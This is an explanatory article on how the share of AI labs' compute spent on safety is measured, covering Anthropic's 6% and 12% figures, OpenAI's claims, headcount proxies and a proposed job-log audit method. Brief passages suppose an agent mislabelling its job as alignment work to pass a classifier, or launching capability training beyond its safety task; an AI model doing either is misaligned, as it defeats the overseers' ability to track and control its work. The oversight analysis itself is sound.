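# Will most AI compute go to safety work? How the safety share is measured and where it may go

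## What does it mean to say that compute goes to safety?

Companies that build AI use part of their computing power for safety, by testing new models for dangerous abilities, training them to behave as intended, and monitoring them once they are running. Some people expect this share to keep growing, perhaps until it takes up most of the world's AI computing power.

The claim that most AI compute will go to safety work is about a proportion, so the same facts can make it true or false depending on which computing power the total includes. Explaining this requires defining some units first.

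### Units

"Compute" means the processing work that AI chips do. People can measure it in operations (single additions and multiplications), in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in money, since many developers rent their chips.

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of compute. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that tracks the AI industry, therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's widely used H100 data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on very short numbers) that a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 chip can perform 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two thirds of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about two and a half H100s. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon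 runs in Indiana for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, come to about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

Dividing a company's cloud spending by the rental price of a chip gives the amount of compute it is buying. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending on cloud computing at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year and paying about $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that would keep about 209,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Because both inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence range of 145,000 to 298,000.

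The H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic, but newer chips have improved faster at running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) than at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Monitoring agents for safety consists largely of running other models, so a count in H100-equivalents may well understate how much monitoring a new chip can do.

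### Who uses compute, and for what

A company's research compute is all the compute it uses to develop models. This includes experiments, the large training runs that produce a model for release, and increasingly the AI agents that help staff with both. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Most people encounter it as customers, when a chatbot answers them, but researchers also use it when they test a model or have an agent write code.

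OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The research half was about 900,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024 research took a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Anthropic leans further towards research. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI, relying on reporting by The Information, attributes $4.1 billion of its spending that year to training. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing is a better source for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of an $8.95 billion compute bill, and that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. These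 are bounds because the company runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them. Internal use includes staff running Claude for any purpose, so the share that went to research itself could be lower.

Spending on compute is growing very fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Another source supports the quarterly figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports a rise of $14.4 billion, or 329%, for the first nine months of the year, which implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter. Some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more compute. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss,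 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) mentions $5 billion of capacity that Anthropic secured through short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than multi-year contracts.

For the leading laboratories side by side, the best figures are Epoch AI's estimates of the chips that each was using at the end of 2025, for research and inference together:

| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
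|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported in the table. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that this could power 1.74 million chips, given the mix Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside their parent companies knows well how the chips are divided among uses. Both parent companies own enormous numbers of chips but also use them to recommend videos and place advertisements, and Google rents many out.

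### Safety work that uses compute

Safety training changes how a model behaves. For example, a developer might have a model answer many thousands of requests, including a few for help with building a weapon. The developer would then score the answers and adjust the model so that it refuses those few requests and still helps with the rest. Generating the answers and making each adjustment both take compute.

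Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided. Developers typically schedule them during training and before and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The compute a test uses depends on how long the model may work at it. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, recommends that developers estimate dangerous capabilities at several inference budgets (reprinted in *AI #172*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter). Each extra budget means running the test again, and the largest budget will usually account for most of the compute.

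Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In one common method, researchers run the model on a lot of text, record its internal signals, and train a second, simpler network to sort those signals into recognisable concepts. Interpretability is part of alignment research, which looks for ways to make models behave as their developers intend even when nobody is watching. AI agents now do some of that research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an article on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, describes a project in which nine copies of Claude proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on an open-ended safety problem. They worked for a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured; two human researchers closed 23% in a week. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic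 spends $18,000 on compute in about 14 seconds. One project is weak evidence of what a whole research programme would need, but it shows that useful alignment research can be very cheap by these companies' standards.

Other safety work continues for as long as the models run. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion of these screening decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or somewhat over 20,000. Safeguard classifiers do the equivalent work for customers' use, checking requests and answers for signs of misuse. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen more contagious, the classifier,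 which is itself a model, can stop the exchange before an answer appears. It has to check every request, although nearly all are harmless.

These activities grow for different reasons. Screening agents and customers grows with traffic, so its share of total compute stays about the same unless each check uses more compute. Evaluations grow with the number of models and the length of the tests. Alignment research grows when someone decides to give it more chips. Safety would therefore take over most compute only if checking per unit of traffic became much heavier or research compute were deliberately shifted to safety.

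Safety work can also grow without its share growing. Anthropic's annualised spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about ninety times what it spent in 2023. If safety had received a fixed 5% throughout, safety spending would have grown from roughly $22 million to $2 billion a year.

### Shares and overheads

Writers on this subject use two kinds of percentage that are easy to confuse. A share is safety compute as a percentage of a total that includes it. An overhead is the extra compute a safety measure adds, as a percentage of the compute used for the work it protects.

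Suppose a workload uses an amount *W* of compute, and monitoring it adds an overhead *m*, so that the monitors use *mW*. The enlarged total is *W* + *mW*, or *W*(1 + *m*). The monitors' share of it is

*s* = *mW* / *W*(1 + *m*) = *m* / (1 + *m*).

An overhead of 50% is thus a share of one third. The difference hardly matters for small numbers, since an overhead of 5% is a share of 4.8%. It matters much more for the claim that safety will take most compute, because a share of one half requires an overhead of 100%, with as much compute used to monitor the work as to do it. A share of three quarters requires an overhead of 300%. In general, a share *s* requires an overhead of *m* = *s* / (1 − *s*).

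The conversion assumes that the monitors cover the entire workload, but often they cover only part of it. If agents account for a fifth of a company's original workload and monitoring adds 50% to that fifth, the company's total compute rises by 10%, and monitoring makes up one eleventh of the new total, about 9%. Applying the 50% overhead to the whole workload would give a share of one third, more than three times the actual figure.

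### Most of which compute?

The narrowest total in use is one company's research compute. In the best-known disclosure, which uses this total, about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. Work that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of several measurements meant to let outsiders follow what happens inside frontier AI companies.

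If the total is all the compute a company uses, it includes the compute that serves customers. Suppose OpenAI had given half of its research compute to safety in 2025, when research and inference used roughly equal amounts. Safety would have received about a quarter of the company's compute, plus whatever was used to check customers' traffic. Giving safety all of the research compute would have raised its share to about half. For safety's share to be clearly more than half, a company with this split would also need to monitor its inference heavily.

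The widest total is all the AI chips in the world, and the claim is much harder to satisfy by that measure. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. A quarter of OpenAI's compute, as in the example above, would be about 2.5% to 4% of the world's. Much of the rest of the world's compute runs recommendation systems, image and audio generators, models for biology, and language models from smaller developers.

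The five leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter of a year, or about 12 million if it was two quarters. The laboratories' total is 38% of the first figure and 51% of the second. So even if the five had used every chip they had for safety, it probably still would not have been the main use of AI compute in the world.

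The safety share depends on who uses the chips, so counting compute by owner would be misleading. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from such companies and decide what to run on them.

The laboratories' share of the world's compute may soon exceed half. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In what it calls a naïve illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. That pace could well break down sooner, since the two cannot keep outgrowing the supply of chips once they use most of it. If it did hold, how two companies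 divide their chips would largely determine the share of the world's AI compute that goes to safety.

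## How much of their compute do the laboratories say goes to safety?

About 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in a sample week from 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic announced the figure on 17 September, five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), the company argued that compute shows where a developer concentrates its efforts and how they change over time.

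### What the 6% covers

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, the company calls its figure conservative because it leaves out work that helped safety and capability equally. If such work took a tenth of research compute, for example, counting it as safety would raise the share from 6% to 16%.

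The share would be lower under a stricter rule. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a standard format for these disclosures that counts work with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. For example, they would count a project as capabilities work if it mainly aimed to stop a model from deceiving its users but also made the model somewhat better at following instructions. Anthropic would presumably count the same project as safety work, so its safety share was at most 6% by Dean and Larsen's standard. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

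The 6% also doesn't show how much compute Anthropic spends on monitoring. Safeguard classifiers run alongside the service to customers, so they would not normally count as research compute. Dean and Larsen list them separately in an example disclosure, where capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute, other research 4% and safeguard classifiers another 4%. Other research is then about 6% of all research compute, close to Anthropic's figure, but adding the classifiers doubles the company's safety compute. These numbers are only an example, and Anthropic's classifiers may use more or less.

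Anthropic spends about $750 million a week on compute at its third-quarter rate. If research took two thirds of that, as training, research and internal use together did in the first half of the year, safety work's 6% share of research compute came to around $30 million in the sample week, and perhaps less, since spending was rising through the quarter. That would pay for more than 1,600 projects like the one in which nine copies of Claude worked on a safety problem for $18,000. The $30 million is about 4% of Anthropic's spending on all compute, including what serves customers.

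One week is a small sample, because the share depends on whatever else the company is running. Suppose research uses 100 units of compute in a normal week and safety gets 6 of them. If the company starts a training run that needs another 25 units, safety's share drops to 4.8%, even though the safety teams' work hasn't changed. If the company instead halts a run that was using 30 units and leaves those chips idle, the share rises to 8.6%. Evaluations also make the share vary, since developers run many of them shortly before a release. Measurements from a series of weeks would be much more informative, and Anthropic plans to publish them regularly, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

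Anthropic warns against treating the 6% as a measure of how much effort it puts into safety. Infobae reports the company as saying that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. This is plausible, since a researcher who spends a month reading transcripts to work out why a model lied may use almost no compute, while a colleague testing a new training method may use thousands of chips.

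Suppose 16% of a company's researchers work on safety, and each uses a third as much compute as a capabilities researcher. Safety would then get 6% of the company's research compute. The caveat is therefore a good reason not to infer from the 6% that Anthropic neglects safety. But it doesn't support the prediction that most compute will go to safety, because work that needs little compute will never use most of it.

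The figures are Anthropic's own. The company plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and their duties would include monitoring these measurements. Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on slowing down. The July share was measured while the company was still competing at full speed, so it is a poor guide to how Anthropic would divide its chips under an agreement.

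### The 12% figure

Anthropic gave a second percentage, 12%, and press accounts disagree about what it means. The Indian Express reports that safety's share of compute rose to 12% "for research carried out by AI itself". Infobae, Mint, Business Today and the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, interpret it the same way. On this reading, 12% of the compute used for research driven by Anthropic's AI agents went to safety.

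Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, by Ghaffary, says that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all the company's research compute. If so, the 12% would not measure safety work.

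The first reading is very probably correct. Five outlets give it, in three languages, and four of them explicitly describe both the 6% and the 12% as safety's share of a particular pool of compute. Ghaffary's range also makes sense only if both percentages are safety shares. Only EconoTimes reads the figures differently, and its article appeared more than five weeks after the announcement. Its version is possible, since agents could well have used 12% of research compute in July, but it would be odd for every earlier account to have made the same mistake.

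Ghaffary's phrase "safety monitoring" is misleading. Anthropic reported its oversight of agents separately, and the examples in Infobae are of research and testing. The announcement does not support the claim that Anthropic spends up to an eighth of its compute on watching its own systems. The phrase "computing resources" is also too broad, because it covers everything the company runs, while the figure is a share of research compute.

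On the likelier reading, the two percentages set a limit on how much research compute the agents could have used. Let *a* be the fraction of research compute that went to AI-driven research. The safety work within it used 0.12*a* of all research compute. That cannot be more than the 0.06 that all safety work used, so *a* cannot be more than about one half. The safety share of the remaining research, which people drove, was

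(0.06 − 0.12*a*) / (1 − *a*).

If agents drove a fifth of research compute, safety took 12% of that fifth and 4.5% of the rest, and agents drove 40% of safety compute. Whatever share of research compute agents drove, their share of safety compute was twice as large. By this measure, safety research at Anthropic was apparently more automated than research as a whole.

The fraction *a* is hard to determine. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint explains that this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The company derived the 26% from internal work records such as Slack messages, so it is a fraction of the work rather than of the compute, and it describes August rather than July. The shares of work and compute can differ because a task that an agent leads may need a single chip for an hour, while a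 training run that a person leads may need a whole data centre for weeks.

That difference probably explains much of the gap between 6% and 12%. The largest training runs use enormous amounts of compute, mostly to make models more capable, and people still direct them. The 12% figure therefore excludes them, which makes safety a larger share of the compute that remains. Anthropic's overall safety share won't necessarily climb towards 12% as agents take over more research. If agents also take over the largest training runs, the compute for those runs will count towards the AI-driven total and could lower the 12% figure.

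### OpenAI's 5% to 10%

MIT Technology Review reported in September 2026 that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had moved 5% to 10% of compute from training new models to safety. This figure is not comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because it does not include the safety work that OpenAI was already doing.

If the percentage refers to all of OpenAI's research compute, a safety share of 2% before the move would have risen to 7% to 12%, and a share of 15% would have risen to 20% to 25%. Chen's statement would be true in either case. OpenAI promised 20% for safety research in 2023, but that figure can't be used as the starting share, because people who spoke to Fortune (2024) said the responsible team never received anything close to it.

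The size of OpenAI's shift also depends on what the 5% to 10% is a percentage of. OpenAI splits its compute roughly evenly between research and inference, so moving 5% to 10% of its research compute would change only 2.5% to 5% of the company's total. If Chen meant 5% to 10% of the compute that had been training new models, the amount would be smaller still, since experiments and other research also use a lot of compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, 5% to 10% of all its compute would be worth $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year, well above the roughly $1.5 billion a year implied by Anthropic's July week. If the percentage applies only to research or training compute, OpenAI's shift could be worth less than Anthropic's whole safety programme.

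A shift of compute from training to safety can also be temporary. If compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI used as an illustration, a training budget that lost a tenth of its compute would return to its old size in less than a month. Safety would keep its larger share only if the company kept assigning it the same proportion of new chips.

Events at OpenAI in August show that a lab can reassign a lot of compute without anyone outside learning what share goes to safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company moved Astra, a new model, into higher-security environments after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other classes of model rose by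 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These three percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. Out of every 100 chips, about 15 left Astra, about 13 of which went to other models and about 2 of which dropped out of the count. So OpenAI reassigned about 13% of this compute within a week for a safety-related reason, which is more than the upper end of Chen's range. But the other models may have been used for capabilities research, safety research or anything else, so the compute did not necessarily go to safety work.

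The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. The system covers only the riskiest work, so this figure does not show what share of the company's total compute goes to safety.

### Estimating the share without compute figures

Estimates of total compute at Google DeepMind and Meta are too uncertain for an outsider to calculate a precise safety share. If an insider revealed that Google DeepMind used 50,000 H100-equivalents for safety work, the share could still be anywhere from 2% to 5%, based on Epoch AI's range for the laboratory's total compute. The same number of chips at Meta's laboratory would mean a share of between 3% and 8%. The range for SpaceXAI is much narrower, so a reliable figure for its safety compute would give a fairly precise share.

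Some people count employees instead of compute. After OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to provide numbers, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist published in Mint asked the London firm Glass.ai to investigate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy. That is at most 3.4% of the laboratories' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, nearly a third.

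The count has errors in both directions. Glass.ai included people with general titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might work on safety, safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people to report flaws. It also counted work to keep AI tools secure and to avoid harming users' mental health as safety, a broader definition than many researchers would use. But because it searched public profiles, it would have missed people whose profiles were vague or out of date.

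Three of the companies objected that the numbers were too low. Anthropic said it builds safety into all its key teams and that the estimate "materially understates the number of people" who work on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed across the company. None of them gave a different number, and xAI did not reply. The objection has some merit, because an engineer who spends half her time on safety may not be counted. But a company that thinks the estimate is wrong could easily publish its own, along with the definition it used.

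Even a perfect headcount would be a poor guide to compute. Let *p* be the fraction of employees who work on safety, and suppose that each of them uses *r* times as much compute as the average colleague. Safety's share of compute is then

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 3.4%, the share is 1.2% if safety staff use a third as much compute as other employees, and 6.6% if they use twice as much. Either is possible, because Anthropic's caveat suggests that safety researchers use less than capabilities researchers do, but the 11,000 employees also include salespeople, lawyers and accountants, who use hardly any compute. If only half of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, the 373 safety staff would be nearly 7% of them.

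Headcount tracks results only loosely, as two examples in the Mint column show. The column notes that one person was the main writer of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document on how Claude should behave, and that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding. It presents these as evidence that companies get a lot of publicity for small efforts, but they show equally well that a few people can have a large effect. The compute needed to train Claude on its constitution also doesn't depend on how many people wrote it. Headcounts will probably become even less useful as each researcher directs more agents.

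Another substitute is safety's share of a company's published papers. This probably makes safety look larger than it is, because AI companies rarely publish their capabilities work. As the Mint column notes, they typically refuse to explain how they develop their most powerful models or what data they train them on, and a Stanford University study suggests that they have become more secretive. They have a commercial reason for this, since a better training method is worth more if competitors don't know it. A company gives up little by sharing a new test for deception, and doing so may improve its reputation.

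Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety accounts for 40% of its papers but only 10% of its projects. If it publishes only 2 capabilities papers instead, safety's share of its papers rises to 80%, although its research has not changed. In both cases, safety's share of compute could be lower than 10%, since the unpublished projects include the large training runs. Paper counts are useful for tracking what a company studies in public, but they can't show how it divides its compute.

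The figures with definite numbers measure different things over different periods:

| Figure | What was counted | Out of what | Period | Who produced or checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: about 6% | Compute for safety work, excluding work that advanced safety and capability equally | Compute used for AI research | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic's own measurement; it plans to bring in outside evaluators |
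| Anthropic: about 12% | Compute for AI-driven safety work, on the likelier reading | Compute used for AI-driven research | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic's own measurement; it plans to bring in outside evaluators |
| OpenAI: 5% to 10% | Compute moved from training new models to safety | Unclear: all compute, research compute or training compute | Reported September 2026 | A statement by Mark Chen of OpenAI |
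| Glass.ai: at most 3.4% | 373 people identified as working full time on safety | More than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | 2026 | Glass.ai, from public sources; three of the companies called it too low |

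## How is a safety share worked out, and can outsiders check it?

According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledged when it published its own figures that AI companies have no standard method for measuring how they divide their compute. Dean and Larsen proposed a detailed method on 17 November 2026. They want to slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research, so they designed their method mainly to measure how much capabilities research a company does. This makes it hard to work out a safety share from the results.

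### From a log of jobs to a list of percentages

Under Dean and Larsen's method, a company keeps a database of all the jobs that run on its chips. Every entry records how many chip-hours the job used, on which type of chip and over what period. Entries for research also record the owner, the code and the datasets. Entries for customers' use record the account, the model, the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and whether the conversation is later used for training. Entries for employees' use of models are similar. A monitor's entry also links to the workload it checks, so anyone with access to the database can calculate the monitoring overhead for that workload.

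Dean and Larsen illustrate the database with a few invented entries. In one, a researcher runs a training script on a collection of web text for 96,000 hours of GB200 time. In another, a customer uses a model for 41 million tokens. A misuse classifier has its own entry, also for 41 million tokens, presumably because it checked all of that customer's traffic.

The company then converts all chip-hours to a single unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. The training job above used roughly 240,000 of these.

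This conversion can change the safety share a lot if safety teams use different chips from everyone else. Suppose they use 10 H100 hours while the rest of the company uses 90 GB200 hours, and each GB200 hour counts as 2.5 H100 hours. Safety gets 10% of the chip-hours but only 10 / (10 + 225), or 4.3%, of the H100-equivalent hours. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios so that readers can redo the calculation with different ones.

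Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using models inside the company for any of these purposes. A large laboratory runs too many jobs for people to review them all, so much of the sorting would fall to the AI classifiers. Business Today notes that Anthropic lists using AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties with such measurements. For example, an agent might describe its job as an alignment experiment, and a classifier that relied on the description would accept it.

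The last thing to estimate is idle compute, which includes spare chips for replacing broken ones, chips that are down, and new racks that the company hasn't started using. One simple way to estimate it is by subtraction. A company with a million H100-equivalents has 336 million H100-equivalent hours available in two weeks. If the jobs in its database add up to 312 million, about 7% of its compute was apparently idle. However, some of the missing hours could belong to jobs that nobody logged. Electricity meters would help settle this, because a working chip draws much more power than an idle one.

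### One company, several safety shares

Besides the 64% for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers, Dean and Larsen's example company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers in the ordinary way and another 2% to serve customers whose conversations it later trains on. The remaining 7% is idle. The company could calculate at least four safety percentages from these numbers, all of them arithmetically correct:

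| What the company counts as safety | Out of what | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All research | 4 / (64 + 4) | 5.9% |
| Other research and safeguard classifiers | All compute | (4 + 4) / 100 | 8% |
| Other research and safeguard classifiers | Compute in use | (4 + 4) / 93 | 8.6% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Customer inference | 4 / (19 + 2) | 19% |

The 19% is an overhead, equivalent to a share of 4 / 25, or 16%. A company could truthfully announce the 19% to look careful or the 5.9% to look fast.

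Idle chips also affect the comparison. Suppose the company installs new racks equal to 15% of its existing compute but hasn't started using them. Safety falls from 8% to 7% of all compute but stays at 8.6% of the compute in use. The share of compute in use is therefore steadier for a company that is growing quickly.

The first three rows assume that all "other research" is safety research, which Dean and Larsen don't claim. They define the category as research with no more than a minimal benefit to capabilities. A study of how chatbots affect the job market would qualify, though most people wouldn't call it AI safety. If only half of the category were safety work, safety's share of research would be 2 / 68, or 2.9%.

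Some of the 64% could also be safety research. If 4 of those 64 points went to alignment work that also made the models more capable, and all of the other research was about safety, the share would be 8 / 68, or 11.8%. So the same disclosure fits a safety share of 3% or 12% of research compute, depending on facts that the six percentages leave out.

This is a weakness only for measuring safety work. Dean and Larsen think that the exact definition of capabilities work matters little as long as a company can't use its other research compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities. Counting some safety work as capabilities research does little harm to a limit on capabilities research, but the limit fails if companies can classify capabilities work as other research. Measuring safety work would require splitting both research categories further.

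### Work that is difficult to classify

A lot of research helps with both safety and capability. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers came largely out of safety research, and it also turned those models into usable commercial chatbots. An accountant would have had trouble labelling the early experiments as safety or capability work, even with full access to the code.

Dean and Larsen's rule and Anthropic's can give quite different results for work that helps both safety and capabilities. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 3 go to work that only helps safety, 3 to safety work that also helps capabilities a little, 10 to work that helps both equally, and 84 to capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count any work that benefits capabilities as capabilities research, so they would report 3% as non-capabilities research. Of the work that helps safety, Anthropic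 leaves out only the part that helps both equally, so it would presumably report 6% as safety.

Neither rule is easy to apply. Anthropic's requires someone to compare two unlike benefits, such as a lower rate of deception and a better score on a coding test. Dean and Larsen's is simpler, since a reviewer only has to decide whether the work benefits capabilities at all. But reviewers who took it literally would have to put nearly everything under capabilities, because finding out how a model fails usually helps someone improve it. Dean and Larsen's description of other research allows for minimal benefits, so the reviewer still has to judge what is minimal.

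A regulator would find it even harder than the company does to judge what research is for. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that most research will probably be a mixture and that the company will always know more about it than the regulator. The group's preferred solution is to require the company to publish the research, whatever its purpose. A company that used compute set aside for safety to do capabilities research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with all of its competitors. An auditor would mainly need to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

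Publication has a drawback too. Researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's newest models and code, because publishing the experiments would reveal how these work. The results could then be less useful. AI Futures Project suggests exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, with auditors ruling on requests to withhold more. It also considers private review a competitive alternative. Auditors would judge the research in private and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its main models. In its own modelling, the group assumes that safety research helps capabilities about a fifth as much as the same amount of compute spent on capabilities research. This assumption suggests that even supporters of safety research expect it to advance capabilities considerably.

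Safety training inside a main training run raises a different problem, because one job serves two purposes. Suppose 2% of the examples in the 96,000-hour job teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Dividing the job by number of examples would assign 1,920 hours to safety. Dividing it by answer length would assign nearly 4,000 if the answers in those examples were twice as long as the others. Dean and Larsen's rule counts the training of more capable models as capabilities work, which avoids the calculation. The rule is simple, but a company could put much more effort into safety training without any change in its reported figures.

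Data filtering has a similar problem. A company might remove papers on dangerous viruses from its training data so that the model never learns from them, or remove badly written web pages so that the model learns faster. The two jobs could use the same code and the same number of chip-hours. Dean and Larsen list filtering among the central examples of capabilities work, so a reviewer would have to make an exception to count removing the virus papers as safety work.

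Evaluations are hard to classify because the right label depends on how the results are used. One invented entry in the example database is an evaluation script that uses 12,400 hours of GB200 time on a set of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks for training and scoring models. A safety team might be checking whether the model cheats, or a research team might be deciding which version of the model to develop further. Both teams could also use the same scores, and the second use might come weeks after the company labelled the job.

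How evaluations are labelled affects what companies do. If all evaluations count as capabilities work, a company that doubles its safety testing will appear to be doing more capabilities research, and a legal limit on such research might force it to test less. If evaluations never count as capabilities work, companies will have a reason to describe ordinary experiments as evaluations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, discusses this tension in laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. It calls for accounting standards that reduce gaming without discouraging responsible risk reduction, and that different companies and countries can apply consistently. A standard for safety shares would need to meet the same goals.

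Agents make the safety share harder to work out because they start other jobs. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to test a new safety monitor. The agent uses 20 chip-hours itself and launches 50 training jobs that use 100 chip-hours each. If those jobs inherit the agent's safety label, the test adds 5,020 chip-hours to the safety total, but it may add only 20 if nobody can trace the jobs back to the agent.

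For this reason, Dean and Larsen want the entry for each research job to identify the agent that started it and any jobs or agents that the job starts. An auditor could follow the whole chain, but would still need to check individual jobs, since an agent assigned to safety work might decide it needs a better coding model and start training one. With about 30,000 agents working at once, as at Anthropic in August, nobody could reconstruct these chains from memory.

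Customers' conversations raise the opposite problem, because the company may have to classify work it can't read. Some business customers pay for an arrangement in which the company doesn't keep their data. Dean and Larsen's database would still record the account and the number of tokens, but not a transcript. An auditor could therefore confirm how much compute went to such a customer but learn very little about what the customer did with it.

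### What an auditor could check

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their compute allocation at regular intervals, such as every two weeks, along with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Companies would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research. A project's chance of selection would be proportional to its compute, so a project that used three times as much compute as another would be three times as likely to be selected.

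A sample of this size would catch large misstatements easily. If a fraction *f* of the compute in the category really belongs under capabilities, the chance that *n* independent draws all miss it is

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 30 draws, readers would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one misclassified project if *f* were 10%, 79% if it were 5%, and 45% if it were 2%. If the example company had spent 66% of its compute on capabilities research and 2% on other research, but reported 64% and 4%, half of its reported "other research" would be misclassified. The chance of 30 draws missing all of it would be about one in a billion. These figures assume that the company describes its projects accurately and that readers can recognise capabilities research.

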